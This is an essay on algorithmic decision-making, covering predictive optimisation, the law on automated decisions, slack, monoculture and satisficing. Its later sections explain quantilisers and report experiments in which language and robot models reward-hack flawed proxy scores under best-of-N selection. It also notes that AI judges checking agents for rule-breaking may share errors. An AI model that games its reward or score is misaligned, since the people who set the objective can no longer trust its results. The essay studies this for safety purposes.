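The care of Obermeyer's patients was based on a prediction about each of them, as are many decisions about loans, jobs and bail. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base a decision on the result. They aim to show that these systems lack the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their sellers advertise. They identify seven recurring faults and conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is legitimate before anyone uses it.

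Some of the faults concern the prediction itself. The data often measure something other than what matters, such as cost instead of need. The people in the training data may differ from those the system later judges. Much of what happens in a life depends on events that no data set contains, so even a well-made model will often be wrong. People also adapt to the system once they learn what it rewards, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Narayanan, one of the paper's four authors, cites Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants from videos. Reporters found that it scored the same video much higher with a bookshelf digitally added behind the candidate.

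The other three faults would remain even with better predictions. First, a correct prediction may not show what to do. Two students may be equally likely to leave college, one because she is failing and the other because investors have backed her company, but only the first needs a tutor. Second, if a model works worse for some groups because of how society has treated them, adjusting the model cannot fully correct the problem. Third, a fair process needs explanations and appeals, which require staff, and this reduces the saving that justified the software. Narayanan describes vendors who sell a tool as full automation and then, when it makes mistakes, point to fine print that says a human must always make the final decision.

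That last argument depends on how much checking costs compared with what the software saves. In the benefits office described earlier, checking every refusal used up only an eighth of the saving in running costs. An office might save nothing if each case needed an hour with a lawyer. Another problem for the general critique is that human officials make predictions too. A judge who sets bail is guessing what the defendant will do, usually from less data and without publishing an error rate. Without the software, the judge would still have to guess unless the law stopped basing bail decisions on forecasts.

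An agency with a fixed budget may spend part of it on a model that finds the neediest applicants. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, people benefit more if the agency chooses applicants by a cruder method and spends that money on helping more of them.

In a later essay, Narayanan turns from the model to the organisation around it. He says researchers have debated for years whether algorithms meet statistical definitions of fairness. The best-known dispute was about COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high risk. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that the two rates had been equal. The state would still be locking people up for crimes they had not committed, and a fairness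 test that compares groups does not address that.

He calls it a category error to look for fairness in the model's statistics, because outcomes depend on what officials do with the scores. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the scores were no more biased than the judges had been. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, which nobody could have predicted from the model alone. Within any one county, both groups gained about equally.

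Narayanan also doubts that officials can state their goals in full before anyone builds the software. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover how much they value speed or accuracy only by choosing between particular policies. If so, a demand for explicit objectives may produce a statement that nobody really endorses, or leave the choice to programmers. Narayanan thinks this has happened in the allocation of donated organs, where software has, with little public debate, put saving the most lives or years of life ahead of other ideas about who deserves an organ. He still wants explicit goals, but thinks people should work them out while building and testing the system, when they can see what each choice would do.

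Narayanan is right that a model's statistics do not settle whether a system is fair, but they can still matter a great deal. The bias in the health software came from the quantity it predicted, and changing that quantity removed most of the bias without any reform of the hospitals. A model's error rates are useful evidence that something is wrong, and Narayanan recommends using them that way.

### The case against human officials

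Human officials can be inconsistent, which critics of automation sometimes overlook when they compare real software with an ideal official. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that a Colombian applicant in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Both judges held hearings, but even with most of the procedural protections one could ask for, an applicant's result depended largely on the luck of which judge heard the case.

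Delay also harms people. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that about 110,000 Americans had died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability benefits appeal. Many were already gravely ill, so the figure doesn't show that waiting caused their deaths. But those entitled to the money never got to use it, and the right to a careful hearing did little for people who died before theirs took place.

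The best-known evidence that an algorithm can outperform officials comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a model on New York City records to predict which defendants would fail to return to court if released before trial, then simulated jailing those with the highest predicted risk. This policy could have cut failures to return by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with the same number of failures. It could also have reduced racial disparities.

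Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, since they could observe how these people behaved. They then asked whom the model would jail first to match the stricter judges' jailing rate. This method assumes that the two groups of judges saw similar defendants. The policy was also only simulated, and Kentucky's experience shows how differently judges may respond to real scores. Judges may also have had aims that the model ignored, such as letting a parent keep a job, in which case some of their apparent mistakes were deliberate.

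The study also leaves open how risky a defendant must be before jail is justified. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), whose work Narayanan describes, asked people to choose between being the victim of a specific crime and spending a specific time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If that is correct, releasing most of the defendants being ranked would matter more than improving the ranking.

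Letting judges override the software doesn't guarantee better results. Narayanan cites a study in which only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm's predictions when they overrode it, and those judges seemed to use information the software didn't have. The finding is a reason not to let every official override at will, but also a reason not to remove the officials, since some know things that could save a defendant from a bad decision.

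Much of the conflict between speed and procedure disappears if an office automates only favourable decisions. Nobody loses a hearing when software approves a straightforward claim within a minute, and staff have more time to examine the cases it cannot approve. Some ineligible people will get money, and people with unusual lives will still wait longer than others. But a mistaken payment usually harms the office less than a mistaken refusal harms a poor claimant. This approach does not help with decisions about bail or organ allocation, where favouring one person may put someone else at risk.

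### Where the law limits efficiency

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when legislation authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. People can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision if the exception is based on a contract or consent.

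The word "solely" is an obvious weakness, because a company might avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice partly addressed this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation they can understand of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception, so that a company could rely on it even where a person could have made the decision.

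The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter, but covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it cannot. California adopted a narrower protection in September 2026, when it banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar rule in October 2025.

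All three laws impose constraints, but their effect depends on what the human does. Susienka doubts that supervisors will often overrule a system when their employer wants speed. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", blamed for a machine they barely control. A manager who has ten seconds to review each dismissal complies with the wording of a rule against decisions by AI alone, but the review gives the worker nothing of value. It is harder for employers to comply in name only with the right to written reasons, because a worker can show that the stated reasons are false.

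These protections focus on the most serious decisions, but automation has spread to smaller ones. *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, cites a survey in which one in four EU workers had their schedules set automatically. CEPS argues that the harm comes from what such systems optimise, and so opposes regulating them heavily. An employer could include workers' preferred hours in the system's objective and minimum rest periods in its constraints. CEPS wants workers to help choose the objective and constraints before the employer buys the system.

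That would improve many schedules, and it answers Narayanan's complaint that whoever builds the model often sets the goals. Workers would still need explanations and reviews. A schedule that satisfies most workers' preferences can still give one nurse every night shift in December because someone entered her availability wrongly, and she needs a person who can review her case and correct the schedule.

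## Slack and friction

The nurse with the wrong schedule needs someone who has time to look at her case. Employees' free time and steps that slow a decision are often waste, and a manager who wants the lowest cost per case may want to cut them all. But free time can be slack, which is capacity left unused in normal times so that a system can absorb surprises. A slow step can be friction, which is a delay, cost or step that people keep in a process because it protects something of value.

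Slack is different from robustness and resilience. A system is robust if it keeps working through a disturbance, and resilient if it recovers quickly after a disturbance stops it. A hospital with a backup generator is robust against power cuts, while one without a generator may still be resilient if its engineers can restore power within minutes. Slack often helps with both but doesn't guarantee either. Spare nurses, for example, are little use on a ward they aren't trained for.

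### Why a busy office is slow

Suppose one clerk decides appeals, and each takes an hour of work on average. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time an appeal spends in the office, including the hour of work:

time in the system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the clerk's time that goes on appeals.

| Utilisation | Average time in the system | Paid hours per appeal | Average time if 10% more appeals arrive |
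|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours | 1.25 | 8.3 hours |
| 90% | 10 hours | 1.11 | 100 hours |
| 95% | 20 hours | 1.05 | no limit |
| 99% | 100 hours | 1.01 | no limit |

Delays grow this fast because appeals arrive unevenly. If none arrives on Monday morning, the clerk cannot use those idle hours on Thursday, when six arrive together. Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% cuts the paid time per appeal by about 16% but makes people wait four times as long. Raising it further to 99% cuts paid time by only another 4% and multiplies the delay by five. In the last column, "no limit" means appeals arrive faster than the clerk can decide them, so the queue grows for as long as the increase lasts.

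The formula assumes that appeals arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that a single clerk takes them in order. It also assumes many short cases and a few very long ones. Real offices can do better. At 95% utilisation, the average falls from 20 hours to about 10 if two clerks share one queue, or if a single clerk's cases all take exactly an hour. A large office with routine cases can therefore run closer to full capacity, but its delays will still rise steeply near 100%.

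If software halved the work on each appeal, a clerk who was busy 80% of the time would be busy 40% of the time, and the average appeal would take 50 minutes, including waiting, instead of five hours. But if the manager then gave the clerk twice as many appeals, utilisation would return to 80% and the average would rise to two and a half hours, three times as long as if the manager had kept the slack.

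### Ready for the wrong shock

A planner can prepare for surprises and still make a system fragile. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, describe systems that design or natural selection has optimised for high output despite some hazard. These systems are efficient and robust against the uncertainties they were optimised to handle, but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of a complex organism that can survive large changes in its environment but die when a microscopic pathogen attacks the mechanism that regulates its body.

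Their main model is a forest, which *Re-inventing Willis* explains in simple terms. Lightning strikes some regions more often than others, and fire roads stop a fire from spreading but cost money per mile. Suppose a forest has a western and an eastern half of 100 hectares each, and the owner can afford enough roads to divide it into 12 blocks. A fire burns one whole block. If 98% of strikes hit the west, the best plan is to make ten small blocks there and two large ones in the east. The average loss is then 10.8 hectares per fire, compared with 16.7 hectares if each half had six blocks.

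Suppose the weather changes and lightning strikes both halves equally often. The optimised forest loses 30 hectares per fire on average, while the evenly divided one still loses 16.7. The owner's calculation was correct, but she saved the most where her records showed the least danger. Software would do the same if it set a hospital's staffing from five quiet years of data.

Carlson and Doyle also claim that losses in such systems follow a power law, which means huge losses are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Re-inventing Willis* points out that they derive this by assuming other power laws. The fragility in the example does not depend on the power-law claim.

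### Many users of one model

Slack in one organisation can make up for a failure in another, unless both fail at once. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, makes simultaneous failure more likely, just as one disease can destroy the crops of every farmer who plants the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even without a shock.

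In their model, two firms rank the same candidates and hire one each. They choose in random order, and the second firm takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

In a small example of the problem, one candidate is strong and two are equally weak. A human evaluator ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 55% of the time, second 25% and last 20%.

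| Method | Firm 1 gets the strong candidate | Firm 2 gets the strong candidate | Either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use humans | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 a human | 44.4% | 39.1% | 83.4% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than when they used humans. If the algorithm ranks a strong candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second human evaluator would have given her another chance.

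Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must still be better, on average, than the second person on that list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. But in the example, an algorithm that ranked the strong candidate last less than 18.75% of the time would leave both firms better off than human rankings did.

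The loss in the example is also small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Individuals may still lose a lot. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Peng and Garg (2024) found that a shared algorithm can help applicants find suitable matches but makes results much more variable for high-risk applicants.

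Buying from different suppliers may not prevent monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' answers were more correlated with one another than with the truth, especially among larger models and models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts, so counting providers can overstate diversity. Monoculture may also reinforce itself. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews studies in which models produced less varied text than people do, made their users' work more alike, and produced even less varied text when developers trained them on text from other models.

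The size of the problem depends on the comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Similar training data and methods may explain this, although the models had probably seen some of the answers in training. Even excellent forecasters would share many errors of this kind. If ten experts rightly give an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, all ten have the same error. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measure of excess agreement depends on how researchers define independence and which models and questions they include.

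The evidence is clearer for copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran the same model. By a standard formula, n forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, though the difference could be chance.

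An agency that has ten copies of a model check each refusal therefore gains little more than it would from one check. The AI judges that agreed so often about whether agents had broken rules may have the same problem. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and having one person check a sample of the records may help more than adding another judge.

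### Delays that engineers add

Some engineers go further than keeping spare capacity and make a system slower on purpose. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects examples, the best known of which is IEX, an American stock exchange. Brokers often split a large order among several exchanges. A high-frequency trader who sees the first part arrive can buy shares on the other exchanges before the rest of the order gets there, then profit as it pushes the price up. IEX sends every message through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which adds a delay of 350 microseconds. This gives the rest of the order enough time to reach the other exchanges before the trader does.

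A phone that locks after several wrong passcodes is a more familiar case. A thief whose device could try ten codes a second would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 17 minutes. A one-minute wait after each guess would stretch that to about a week, while an owner who mistypes twice would lose two minutes. Bitcoin also imposes a delay, by making computers solve a puzzle with no other use before they can add transactions to its shared ledger. The puzzle's difficulty adjusts so that the network solves one about every ten minutes, which gives the computers time to agree on one version of the ledger before the next update.

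Ohm and Frankle explain these designs by distinguishing a basic problem from an enhanced one. Software can check whether it has solved the basic problem, such as passing orders between traders. The enhanced problem, such as running a fair market, requires human judgement or values to define success. A design is desirably inefficient if it wastes time, energy or space on the basic problem to solve the enhanced one. Ordinary trade-offs, such as making a sorting program slower to save memory, do not count.

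Designers add friction when they cannot write a value into code. No programmer can tell an exchange to "reject unfair trades", but a delay can make one kind of unfair trade unprofitable. People still have to decide what is unfair. High-frequency traders say that IEX's delay is unfair because it denies them the return on their investment in speed.

Ohm and Frankle suggest that regulators could also require delays. A one-hour wait for facial recognition results might stop a predator from identifying a child in a playground and using the information to win the child's trust. Unlike a ban, a delay is something regulators can lengthen or shorten as they learn what is needed. People who want to slow down AI development make a similar argument on a much larger scale.

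### Friction between branches of government

In *Myers v. United States*, the US Supreme Court decided that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required it. Justice Louis Brandeis (1926) dissented. He wrote that the framers of the Constitution separated the powers of government "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power", and that they relied on friction between the branches to save people from autocracy. He accepted that this friction has drawbacks, such as letting Congress prevent the president from fully carrying out a law by refusing to pay for it.

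American law has moved further from Brandeis's view. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, despite a statute that protected them. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) reports that the majority called *Myers* the "best word on the subject". The ruling does not settle whether Brandeis was right that friction prevents abuse. Friction also blocks good policies and favours people who like things as they are. His argument is strongest if the worst things an unobstructed government might do are much more harmful than the delays that friction causes.

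Automation could weaken this protection without any change to the constitution. A government that needs thousands of officials to carry out an order has to expect that some will object, resign or go to court. If software does the work, the government may need only a few engineers.

### Is it all efficiency in the end?

An economist might say that slack and friction are the efficient way to get what people want, once someone counts the cost of waiting, the risk of fire and the value of a fair market. Ohm and Frankle anticipate this argument and resist it. They use "inefficient" as computer scientists do, to compare a design with a more efficient solution to the basic problem, and they apply the label only where success at the enhanced problem depends on human judgement or values. They concede that the economist's view would prevail without that limit.

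The economist is right about the appeals office. Suppose a clerk costs 40 an hour, each hour of delay costs a claimant 1, and the office decides how many appeals to send to each clerk. An appeal costs about 140 in wages and waiting at 99% utilisation, and 55 at 80%. The cost is lowest, at just under 54, when utilisation is about 86%. This justifies leaving clerks idle for about a seventh of their time, but not running the office at 60%, where an appeal costs 69. Calling slack "efficient" is still meaningful here because the same calculation can show that an office has too much of it.

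The forest owner has a harder problem, because she doesn't know how likely the weather is to change. She can guess 10% and work out a new plan, but then her guess determines the plan, and no probability she enters can cover dangers she has never thought of.

The economist's reply is empty if people choose the value of a right to fit the conclusion. Suppose a jury trial costs 20,000 more than a quick hearing before a judge, and someone argues that jury trials must be efficient because a society that keeps them evidently values the right to a jury at more than 20,000. By that reasoning every existing institution is efficient, so nobody could criticise one as inefficient. A claim that friction is efficient must rest on values stated beforehand, and it must be possible for the claim to turn out false.

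Brandeis's kind of friction also fails as a check if the president can ignore the Senate whenever the delay seems to do more harm than good, because the president is then the one making that judgment. It makes more sense to treat the Senate's consent as a constraint than as one more factor to weigh, even for people who originally chose the rule because of its consequences.

### Who has to wait

Friction can also stop the wrong people. A phone's delay hinders a thief far more than the owner, but forms and interviews for public benefits often hinder the intended recipients more than others. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public policy professors Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning what help exists, complying with its demands, and enduring the stress and stigma of the process. All three are harder to bear for people who are poor,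 ill or badly educated, who are often the people a programme exists to help.

Some economists have defended such hurdles by arguing that only people who really need a benefit will take the trouble to get it. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li tested this in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), using the closure of American Social Security offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The closures had disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified, especially those with little education. Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than longer journeys, so the government had created a new obstacle for claimants by cutting slack.

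Automation can make this imbalance worse, as Robodebt did when it left claimants to find their own old payslips. An agency could do more of that work by searching its own records before it asks a claimant for anything.

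## Aiming for enough instead of the most

An appeals office that keeps its clerks idle a seventh of the time to minimise total costs is still optimising. A more modest rule is to accept any arrangement that is good enough. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, called this "satisficing" in 1956 and used it to describe how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions. Some moral philosophers have since used the word for the view that an act can be right even when the person knew of a better one. A group of environmental economists use it for sufficiency, the idea that societies should consume enough for a decent life and no more than the planet can sustain. If AI makes it easy to find the best option, Simon's argument becomes much weaker, but the other two ideas don't depend on how hard it is to find the best option.

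### A shortcut for limited minds

Simon's satisficer sets an aspiration level, a result that would be acceptable, and takes the first option that reaches it. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat. Flats score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally common, and she counts the trouble of each viewing as a loss of 2 points. Her best policy is to take the first flat that scores at least 80. If she has found one that scores exactly 80, another viewing has a 20% chance of finding a better one, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain is 2 points, which only offsets the trouble of the viewing. She will view five flats on average.

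If software reduces the effort of a viewing to the equivalent of 0.02 of a point, the best threshold rises to 98 and the average search to 50 flats. If searching took no effort, she would look at every flat and take the best one. On this account, satisficing only saves effort, so AI would make much satisficing unnecessary.

But she can calculate the threshold of 80 only if she knows how common good flats are, and most people don't. Simon thought that people start with a rough aspiration level, raise it when good options turn out to be easy to find, and lower it when they are scarce. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated a program that works towards such a level by choosing repeatedly among actions with unknown chances of a reward. Once an action meets the target, the program tends to stick with it, and while none does, it tends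 to try the actions it has tried least. When the target was higher than any action could deliver, the program never settled, and it lost less if it could adjust the target in light of the evidence. When the target lies between the best action and the second best, only the best one qualifies, so satisficing is the same as optimising.

Shinriki and colleagues deny that satisficing is merely a less demanding form of optimisation, and point to studies of how animals look for food. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of energy to survive the night. One patch reliably gives 8, and another gives either 12 or nothing with equal chances. The second patch gives less on average, but the bird should choose it because it would certainly die if it chose the first. Reaching the threshold matters more here than the average amount of energy, but the bird can still be described as maximising its chance of survival.

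De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that the best model keeps changing while people look for it, a problem that would remain even if searching took no effort. When a prosecutor's office uses software to decide which cases come first, for example, the software affects which witnesses staff interview and which evidence they analyse, and so changes the cases it was built to rank. De Unánue and Sobrino would therefore ask only whether a model does better than the organisation's current practice. A system for reducing detention before trial passed this test because it produced a smaller and more equitable jail population than the court service's existing rule. To apply the test, an organisation must also say what it does now, including its informal biases, which many find embarrassing.

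When the optimum keeps moving, it makes sense to measure often and distrust small differences between models, but not to use the worse of two models when the difference is large and known. Beating current practice works better as a minimum requirement than as a reason to stop looking. The minister who automated the benefits office chose software that cost less to run than the old office, but compared it only with current practice and so never considered the version with checks on every refusal.

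### Knowingly choosing less

The American philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing as a moral and practical ideal in a 1984 paper and in his book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). In one of his examples, someone turns down a snack she would enjoy because she is fine as she is, not because of her health or weight. In another, a fairy-tale hero who can wish for anything asks only that his family be comfortable. In a third, a hotel manager finds a poor family stranded outside with a broken-down car and offers them a free cabin. She chooses the first one on her list that is large enough and in good repair, without looking for the best.

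Most people would praise the manager, but perhaps because she saves time. Now suppose her computer lists every empty cabin in order of quality. She sees that the best one would cost the hotel no more, but she gives the family the fifth best. Her choice no longer saves time, so anyone who still defends her must hold that a good enough cabin is enough even when a better one is just as easy to give.

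Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher who replied to Slote in 1984, thought such a choice was irrational. He had no objection to ending a search early. But he thought that if the manager knows one cabin is better overall and can offer it without extra expense or effort, she has a reason to prefer it. She has a reason to offer the fifth cabin instead of nothing because it is good enough, but that is no reason to offer it instead of the best one.

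Slote had two replies. One was that a moderate person who has enough doesn't see further enjoyment as a reason to act. This explains why she refuses the snack, but it weakens the example, because someone who doesn't want a snack isn't choosing what she regards as the worse option. In his book he also argued that rationality, like morality, may leave room for doing more than it requires. A person could then admit that she has a reason to take the better option and still rationally decline it.

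This second reply is plausible when the person gives up something of her own. It is weaker when she decides for others, since the family has not agreed to do without the better cabin. Slote could say that the family had no claim to any cabin, but claimants have a legal right to their benefits. An official who could pay all of them correctly at no extra cost, and chose to pay only most of them correctly, could not use this defence.

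In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), the American philosopher Ben Bradley made an objection that applies even if satisficing is rational. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, and the satisficing version permits any act whose results are good enough. Suppose a benefits office considers it good enough to get 95% of decisions right, and its software gets 99% right. If a manager deliberately adds mistakes until the figure falls to 95%, the result is still good enough, so the view permits this. Bradley examined several versions of the view and argued that they all allow people to prevent a better outcome for no good reason.

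Richard Yetter Chappell answered in *Willpower Satisficing* (2019) by setting the threshold on effort instead of results. On his view, people must do as much good as they can with a reasonable amount of willpower. The manager acts wrongly because leaving the software alone would have taken no more willpower than spoiling it. This version also fits the thought that attracted many people to satisficing, that always having to do what is best would be too demanding.

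If people are allowed to do less than the best because always doing the best would demand too much sacrifice, that reason doesn't extend to machines. A program has no willpower to use up, so asking less of it doesn't spare it any sacrifice. The best other reason for having software stop short of the highest score is that the score may be wrong.

### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, designed a form of satisficing for this problem in 2015 and called it a quantiliser. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a trusted distribution, which gives a probability to every available action. This might be how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantiliser ranks the actions by their expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution,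 and picks one of these at random according to its probability. Taylor proved that

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

Keeping only the top tenth of the distribution makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm can grow at most tenfold. If the expected harm was 0.001 under the trusted distribution, it is at most 0.01 when q, the fraction kept, is 0.1, and at most 0.1 when q is 0.01.

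In the earlier search of ten million options, about ten had absurdly high scores because of a fault, and the search chose one of those. Suppose every option is equally likely under the trusted distribution. A quantiliser that uses the top 1% picks at random from 100,000 options, so its chance of picking a faulty one is about 1 in 10,000. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, its choice will be worth about 9.95 on average, close to the maximum of 10.

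Narrowing the choice to the top 1,000 options would improve the sound ones by less than 0.05 on average but raise the chance of picking a faulty one to 1 in 100. All of the top ten would be faulty. *Embedded Agency* warns of this danger. Someone who lowers q sees the scores improve and may get no warning before the failure.

*When to use quantilization* shows that the guarantee is useful only under certain conditions. It treats the true value of an action as its score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and is small on average under the trusted distribution, no other method offers a better guarantee than quantilising. If the hidden part can also be a large benefit, the guarantee fails, because the quantiliser may discard a low-scoring action that would have prevented a disaster. When hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, the only safe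 method is to imitate the trusted distribution exactly, which gives up any improvement on it.

Someone also has to supply the distribution. For driving a car, records of millions of ordinary journeys might be enough. But if researchers want a cure for a cancer that nobody can treat, hardly any of the plans that people would ordinarily try will work, so even the top 1% may all fail.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee too. Suppose it takes three unusual trades in a row to crash a market, and a human trader would make that sequence on one day in a million. A quantiliser that chooses each trade from the top tenth might make it on one day in a thousand, because each choice can multiply the probability by ten. If the crash took six trades and the human odds were the same, the guarantee would be worthless because it would allow a crash every day. Choosing a plan for the whole day would limit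 the increase to ten times, but people would need a trusted distribution of daily plans.

A simpler satisficer, which accepts any plan that reaches a given expected score, may be no safer than a maximiser, because building a maximiser is an easy way to reach the score. A satisficer that tries to be as certain as possible of reaching its target may also behave like a maximiser itself, since one more precaution can always raise the probability slightly. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be very unusual under the trusted distribution. But engineers often solve problems by writing optimisation software, so this may be quite normal under a distribution based on what engineers do. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep its own rule when it improves itself or builds another agent.

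*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested milder selection of this kind. The researchers had a small language model write 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxy reward models to score them. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, they treated a separate reward model's scores as the truth. Relying less on the highest proxy score, which they call hedging, reduced the damage. When the proxy always disagreed with the truth, the best setting was to ignore the proxy and answer as the original model would have.

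*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar test on models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Without selection, the model completed its task safely 43.8% of the time. When the software considered 75 candidate actions and spread its choice over several high scorers, the better settings raised this rate by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Spreading the choice very widely removed most of that gain. No setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error. The researchers call the improvement modest.

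These experiments are good evidence that a developer with a flawed score should sometimes optimise for it less aggressively. They are weaker evidence about Taylor's main concern, an agent capable enough to find a catastrophic plan that no person would consider, because the models tested chose among their own ordinary outputs.

### Enough for everyone

The question of whether to aim for enough also applies to whole economies. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI built in an economy that pursues endless growth will probably pursue growth too, even when this harms people and the environment. They propose satisficing instead, which means meeting several thresholds at the same time without pushing any one objective to an extreme. The thresholds are non-substitutable, so a surplus of one good doesn't make up for a shortage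 of another. For example, a country with excellent hospitals but no clean water would still fail.

O'Neill and colleagues use the Doughnut, a framework that the British economist Kate Raworth drew as two rings. The inner ring marks the least that people need in areas such as health, education and energy. The outer ring marks how much pressure the planet can take, for example from greenhouse gases and water use. A society should be between the two. According to figures they cite, humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs. They would give AI the task of getting everyone between the rings, instead of maximising gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces.

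They also want caps on resources, such as a limit on data centres' energy use. If a data centre under a cap becomes twice as efficient, it can do twice as much computing but cannot use more energy, so the cap prevents the rebound effect. A tax on energy would also discourage waste, but wouldn't guarantee any particular level of total energy use.

Efficiency still matters a great deal under such a cap. A planner who minimises resource use while meeting every need is still solving a standard optimisation problem, with the needs as constraints. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might find the most resource-efficient ways to meet human needs. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) similarly uses the word "satisficing" for a method in which a language model still maximises one aim while keeping others above a threshold. The researchers leave open whether this method reduces over-optimisation.

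*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that departs further from the standard form. People give it an acceptable range for several measures at once, and it looks for a way of acting whose expected totals fall within that range, without combining them into one score. It then chooses among the acceptable options by further criteria, including safety. One weakness is that an average can hide extremes. A heating system that keeps a room at 0 degrees on half the days and at 40 on the rest meets an average target of 20, so designers would also have to limit each day's temperature.

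O'Neill and colleagues want communities to set thresholds for what is "enough" by democratic deliberation, and they recommend forums such as citizens' assemblies. This suits choices that mostly affect the people who make them, such as shorter working hours. It is harder to apply to carbon emissions, because a town that votes itself a generous allowance leaves less for people who had no vote.

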